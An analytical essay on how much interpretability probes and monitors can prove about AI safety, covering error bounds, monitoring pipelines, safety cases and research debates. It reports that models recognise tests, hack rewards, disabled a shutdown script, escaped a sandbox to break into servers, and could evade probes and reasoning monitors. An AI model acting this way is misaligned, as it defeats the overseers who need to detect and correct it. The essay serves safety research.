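Fitted readouts can support the weakest claim well. To test it, developers count the readout's errors on labelled examples that they didn't use for fitting. Even if they find none, the true error rate may be above zero.

Suppose a readout fails with probability *p* on each trial. The chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

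$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%.

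Only trials in which the error could have happened count towards *n*, so honest runs can't be used to measure how often a deception probe misses a lie. At its loosest threshold, the probe in *AgentDecept* caught all 37 deceptive runs in its test, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 7.8%. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, the probe would have to catch all of about 3,000 confirmed cases of deception.

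The trials also have to be independent. Cooney and colleagues drew about 5,000 answers from 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. If a probe's success depends mostly on the prompt, the lies count as closer to 64 independent trials than to thousands, and the bound from a perfect score on them is nearer 5% than 0.1%.

### Where the bound stops applying

The bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose a share *q* of the inputs in real use are of a kind that the testers left out. In the worst case the readout fails on all of them, so the overall failure rate could be as high as

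$$(1-q)\,\frac{3}{n} + q$$

With 3,000 clean trials and a *q* of 5%, this comes to 5.1%. Three million trials would lower it only to 5.0%. The worst case is plausible, because the plain Gemini probe missed nearly all long attacks, though it caught most short ones.

Testing can miss rare failures even when the test cases are representative. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs will be missed by 3,000 test runs about 97% of the time, yet it should happen about ten times in a million real runs. The bound also limits only how often failures happen, not how bad they are. One wrong word in a thousand is excellent for Harrell's decoder, but one act of sabotage in a thousand tasks would be far too many for an agent that looks after a company's servers.

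Attackers make this worse because they can keep trying. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past a safeguard, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also fails, for a different reason, if the model can recognise a test. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognises one, and it recognises 90% of them. Then only 300 of the 3,000 clean trials show how it would behave in real use, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the trials give no bound, because a model that misbehaves only in real use would have the same clean record as a safe one. The testers don't know how many tests the model recognises, so they don't know whether the 0.1% bound holds.

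*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour at a rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, and roughly 8% when Anthropic's researchers steered it away from recognising that it was being tested. The steering vector may have changed other things too, but the 8% result was still a good reason not to treat 0% as an upper bound on the model's rate of misaligned behaviour.

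OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence: standard tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It discusses one weakness of the standard tests, that models may recognise them, and also whether the results carry over to real use.

### Alarms that somebody checks

A probe can be useful for early warning even if most of its alarms are false, as they will be when the behaviour is rare. But it has to catch most of the real cases before the harm is done, and the reviewer needs a way to check whether an alarm is true.

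Reward hacking is a good target for this kind of probe. It occurs when an AI agent earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded, instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal in models' activations when they do this, and probes that detect it as it happens using little compute. A reviewer can often confirm such an alarm by reading what the agent did. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent researchers need to check the result.

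OpenAI uses probes as one part of a larger warning system. In July 2026, agents running on one of its unreleased models escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those tests. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring system OpenAI has expanded since then. Activation probes, which OpenAI calls "Layer 0", flag suspicious activity, and a language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If that model also classes the activity as suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. In sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network records before alerting a person.

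NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms, and sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. According to the Spanish-language Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes*, OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

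A chain like this limits what the probes can add. Suppose they catch 90% of real cases and the reviewer recognises 90% of the cases it sees. Together they catch 81%, or slightly more with the random sample, whereas the reviewer alone would catch 90% if it read everything. The probes save computation, so OpenAI can monitor far more activity than it otherwise could, but they can't catch anything the reviewer would have missed. If either could raise the alarm alone and their mistakes were independent, they would catch 99%. Anthropic's safeguard against weapons requests comes closer to this, because its final score averages the probe's score with the second classifier's.

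The random sample also helps OpenAI measure errors. If the reviewer reads 3,000 randomly chosen pieces of cleared activity and finds nothing wrong, then at most about 0.1% of the cleared activity contains a problem, not counting problems the reviewer can't recognise. The sample comes from real use, so nobody has to stage tests, and OpenAI can repeat the check as its models and their tasks change.

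OpenAI doesn't use the probes to filter some of its most important work. NDTV Profit reports that activity from OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs, which train models by trial and reward, goes straight to the reviewer. So does staff use of Codex, the company's coding agent.

To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the July agents through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no independent party has published a validation of the replay. In September the monitors detected a real escape within 15 minutes, when a model reached the internet from a training environment, and a person was looking at it three minutes later. Both results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the probes contributed.

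Timing matters here as it did with the cursor, where a user had time for several corrections before the movement ended. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes in its frontier training runs. That would have been fast enough in July, but an agent that needed only ten minutes could finish between two checks.

### The weight of probes in a safety case

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which the company calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

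OpenAI's guidelines concern only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists their three parts as training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. For monitoring, OpenAI recommends a live system with high recall that can page someone on duty and pause a run automatically. It also recommends that developers track whether a model recognises tests, with set thresholds that block progress. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to evade the monitors that read it, and training against a probe carries the same danger.

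Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access and uses its strongest models to attack the barriers. As more people get access to a model, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and the limits built into the surrounding system. OpenAI also says that the July incident showed why it shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

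The safety case therefore relies little on probes. They are the monitoring stage that uses the least compute, monitoring is one of several safeguards, and the case doesn't require a probe to establish what the model intends. Google and Anthropic use probes in a similar way to screen for misuse. This limited role is sensible because developers can measure a probe's errors only on known kinds of input.

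### Evidence that a model means no harm

A reviewer can follow up a probe's alarm by reading the transcript or log. The absence of an alarm gives the reviewer nothing specific to follow up, and it is evidence of good intentions only if the probe would have raised an alarm for bad ones.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal. A probe for such goals gives false alarms on 5% of harmless models and detects 80% of harmful ones. If it stays silent, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 2.3%:

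$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 0.023$$

But the 80% detection rate comes from models that researchers trained to have hidden goals. If the probe detects only 10% of goals that arise in some other way, a negative result lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to just 9.5%. The developer can't tell which detection rate applies without examples of such goals.

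Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that a much better instrument is possible. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he compares it to a brain scan that would have a high chance of revealing a model's tendency to lie, desire for power or weakness to jailbreaks. He argues that observing behaviour isn't enough, because the check is meant to find deceit, and asking a model whether it is deceitful is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He thinks the opacity of models also explains why the argument over such risks is so polarised, since nobody can catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts.

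As evidence, he cites an exercise in which one Anthropic team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it without knowing what it was. More than one team succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. This is early evidence that investigators can detect a flaw they know is there, but it doesn't show whether a team that finds nothing can conclude that the model has no flaw.

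The coverage is also small. Amodei reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a feature is a direction in the model's activations that matches a recognisable concept. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3%.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) argues that researchers can use interpretability tools to find signs of misalignment, but can't easily prove that there are none. A deceptive mechanism might be in the part of the model they don't understand, and no one knows whether understanding 90% or 99.99% would be enough. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special-case rules, and a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools give misleading results. Nanda previously thought that looking inside models was the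 realistic route to reliable safeguards.

He is equally doubtful about purely behavioural tests, and thinks that neither approach will give highly reliable safeguards against AI systems far more capable than people. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a loose definition of "highly reliable". By the rule of three, demonstrating that directly would take about 3,000 attempted catastrophes, all stopped.

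One commenter on Nanda's post suggested a way to avoid having to prove a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. One reply agreed in principle, but its writer knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model it covered. Another reply warned that a reconstruction can preserve things its makers haven't noticed, for instance in the exact activation values. The suggestion would give strong assurance if it worked, but current explanations fall far short of what it needs.

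Another commenter thinks much weaker assurance would be enough. On this view, a nearly aligned model will either help its developers align its successor or secretly resist them, so they need to know only whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. A fitted readout can make this comparison more easily than it can measure deception in absolute terms. But a probe's threshold may shift between generations of models, and a successor that deceives in a new way would seem to be improving.

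### Is a mechanistic account worth pursuing?

Researchers who want to explain AI models mechanistically hope to support the strongest claim, that a system is safe in untested situations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by a large group that includes Nanda, presents greater assurance about the behaviour of AI systems as one benefit of progress in the field. Amodei expects better interpretability to help set limits on the range of possible errors, and he thinks AI is missing from many high-stakes uses today because those limits can't yet be set.

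Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think this hope is based on a mistake about what kind of thing an AI model is. Their May 2025 essay in AI Frontiers compares models to the weather, which meteorologists study without following individual molecules, because a model's behaviour also comes from a huge number of weak interactions. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce them to an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. They argue that if someone could, developers would hardly have needed such a large model.

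They also cite earlier attempts to explain how networks work. Saliency maps are pictures meant to show which parts of an image decided a classifier's answer. A 2020 paper found that one method of making them gave almost the same pictures after researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a model with 70 billion parameters used for one task, and those components explained its performance less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

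The argument about size is strongest against explaining a whole model. Explaining one behaviour may take much less, as with the curve detector in InceptionV1. Such a partial explanation helps with finding a particular flaw, but a claim that a model contains no harmful mechanism covers the whole model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Its methods include probes and steering vectors. They say that such methods have already made models more honest and more resistant to attack, and that safety can make progress without a mechanistic account. But their objection that a simplified account misses rare cases also applies to these tools, because a probe compresses a property of the model into a single direction. Kumar's deception probes, for example, failed when the largest model changed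 its writing style.

In 2025, Amodei bet that interpretability would reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027. He feared that powerful AI might arrive first. Hendrycks and Hiscott used his comparison with MRI to argue against him, pointing out that an MRI scan can link areas of the brain to kinds of thought without tracing a thought from neuron to neuron.

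*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes a position between them and reports a result that bears directly on safety assurance. Nanda's team had expected a probe built on the readable features of a sparse autoencoder to generalise better to new kinds of data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. This is evidence against the idea that a readout becomes more dependable when its parts have names people can understand. It is weaker evidence about mechanistic understanding in Craver's sense, because a list of named features doesn't explain how the model produces its behaviour.

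Researchers could sometimes explain a behaviour without examining a model's activations. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like resistance to human control. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When the researchers stated that the shutdown did, the model complied every time, confirming the cause. This result applies to that test, and a deceptive model might not write its reasons down.

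*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a field that judges its methods by their scores on set tasks will keep whatever beats the simpler methods, whether or not it brings any understanding. A probe can indeed beat other methods on a benchmark by picking up something irrelevant. Nanda's team itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a test but miss a careful liar. But without a measurable task, researchers have no obvious way to find out that an attractive explanation is wrong. The random-weights test of the saliency maps was a check of that kind.

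### Explanation as prediction that survives a change

Neuroscientists have also debated whether prediction can replace explanation. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes how neuroscience has been adopting machine learning's interest in prediction while machine learning has been adopting neuroscience's interest in causes. It argues that prediction can't fully replace explanation.

L-DOPA eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, but it can also cause headaches. A program might learn to use headaches to predict, perhaps accurately, which patients are improving. If doctors then gave everyone a painkiller, the headaches would stop but the patients would keep improving, so the predictions would fail. Predictions based on dopamine would still hold. On this account, a causal explanation is a prediction that stays true when somebody intervenes. To find one, researchers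 have to alter parts of the system and see which predictions hold, not just measure accuracy.

A claim about untested situations needs this kind of prediction, which supports Amodei's argument for why mechanisms matter. But much of *Trading places* is about how hard mechanisms are to find. In the worst case, the number of experiments needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons, because researchers would have to silence every combination of them. Fifty neurons have about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, so at a million experiments a second this would take about 36 years. Even an approximate understanding can require exponentially many experiments.

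Interventions can also mislead. An experiment may tie a function to a group of neurons that isn't responsible for it, and researchers can change the same output by altering connections outside the group they identified. A simplified description of a network's activity can match the network's behaviour on the training data but not on new data, where it was supposed to help predict failures.

A commenter on Nanda's post who had worked in neuroscience thought that AI researchers' better access to their subject was a real advantage but didn't remove the basic difficulties. Mechanistic accounts are therefore partial and need checking too. In a safety case, they would add evidence with its own error rate, which is harder to measure than a probe's because researchers have no ground truth for how a large model works.

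### What knowing the mechanism would add

A developer who has only a probe's test results has no other reason to expect the probe to work next month. Suppose researchers established that, before writing a false report, a model always compares what it did with what it is about to claim, and that the probe reads this comparison. They could then predict that the probe would also work on new tasks and in other languages. They would also know to check, after each round of training, whether the model still makes the comparison.

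Knowledge of this kind could also make up for missing labels. In Jayabahu's game, one couldn't tell from conversations with allies whether a probe had learned the flag's true value or the answer the game prescribed. Someone who traced which computation feeds the direction the probe reads might be able to tell, even without having caught the model deceiving a rival.

The word "always" in the first example is hard to justify. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, so a model may have several ways of doing the same thing. If it can write a false report without making the comparison, the probe will miss that report. To rule this out, researchers would again have to prove a negative.

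Testers with even a partial mechanistic understanding can predict where a readout is likely to fail and test there first. Sometimes they need to understand only the readout. For example, the plain Gemini probe averaged its scores over every token, so anyone who knew this could have predicted, without running a test, that a long prompt would hide an attack. But to predict how the activations will change when developers retrain the model, or when the model has learned to hide something, testers need to understand the model itself.
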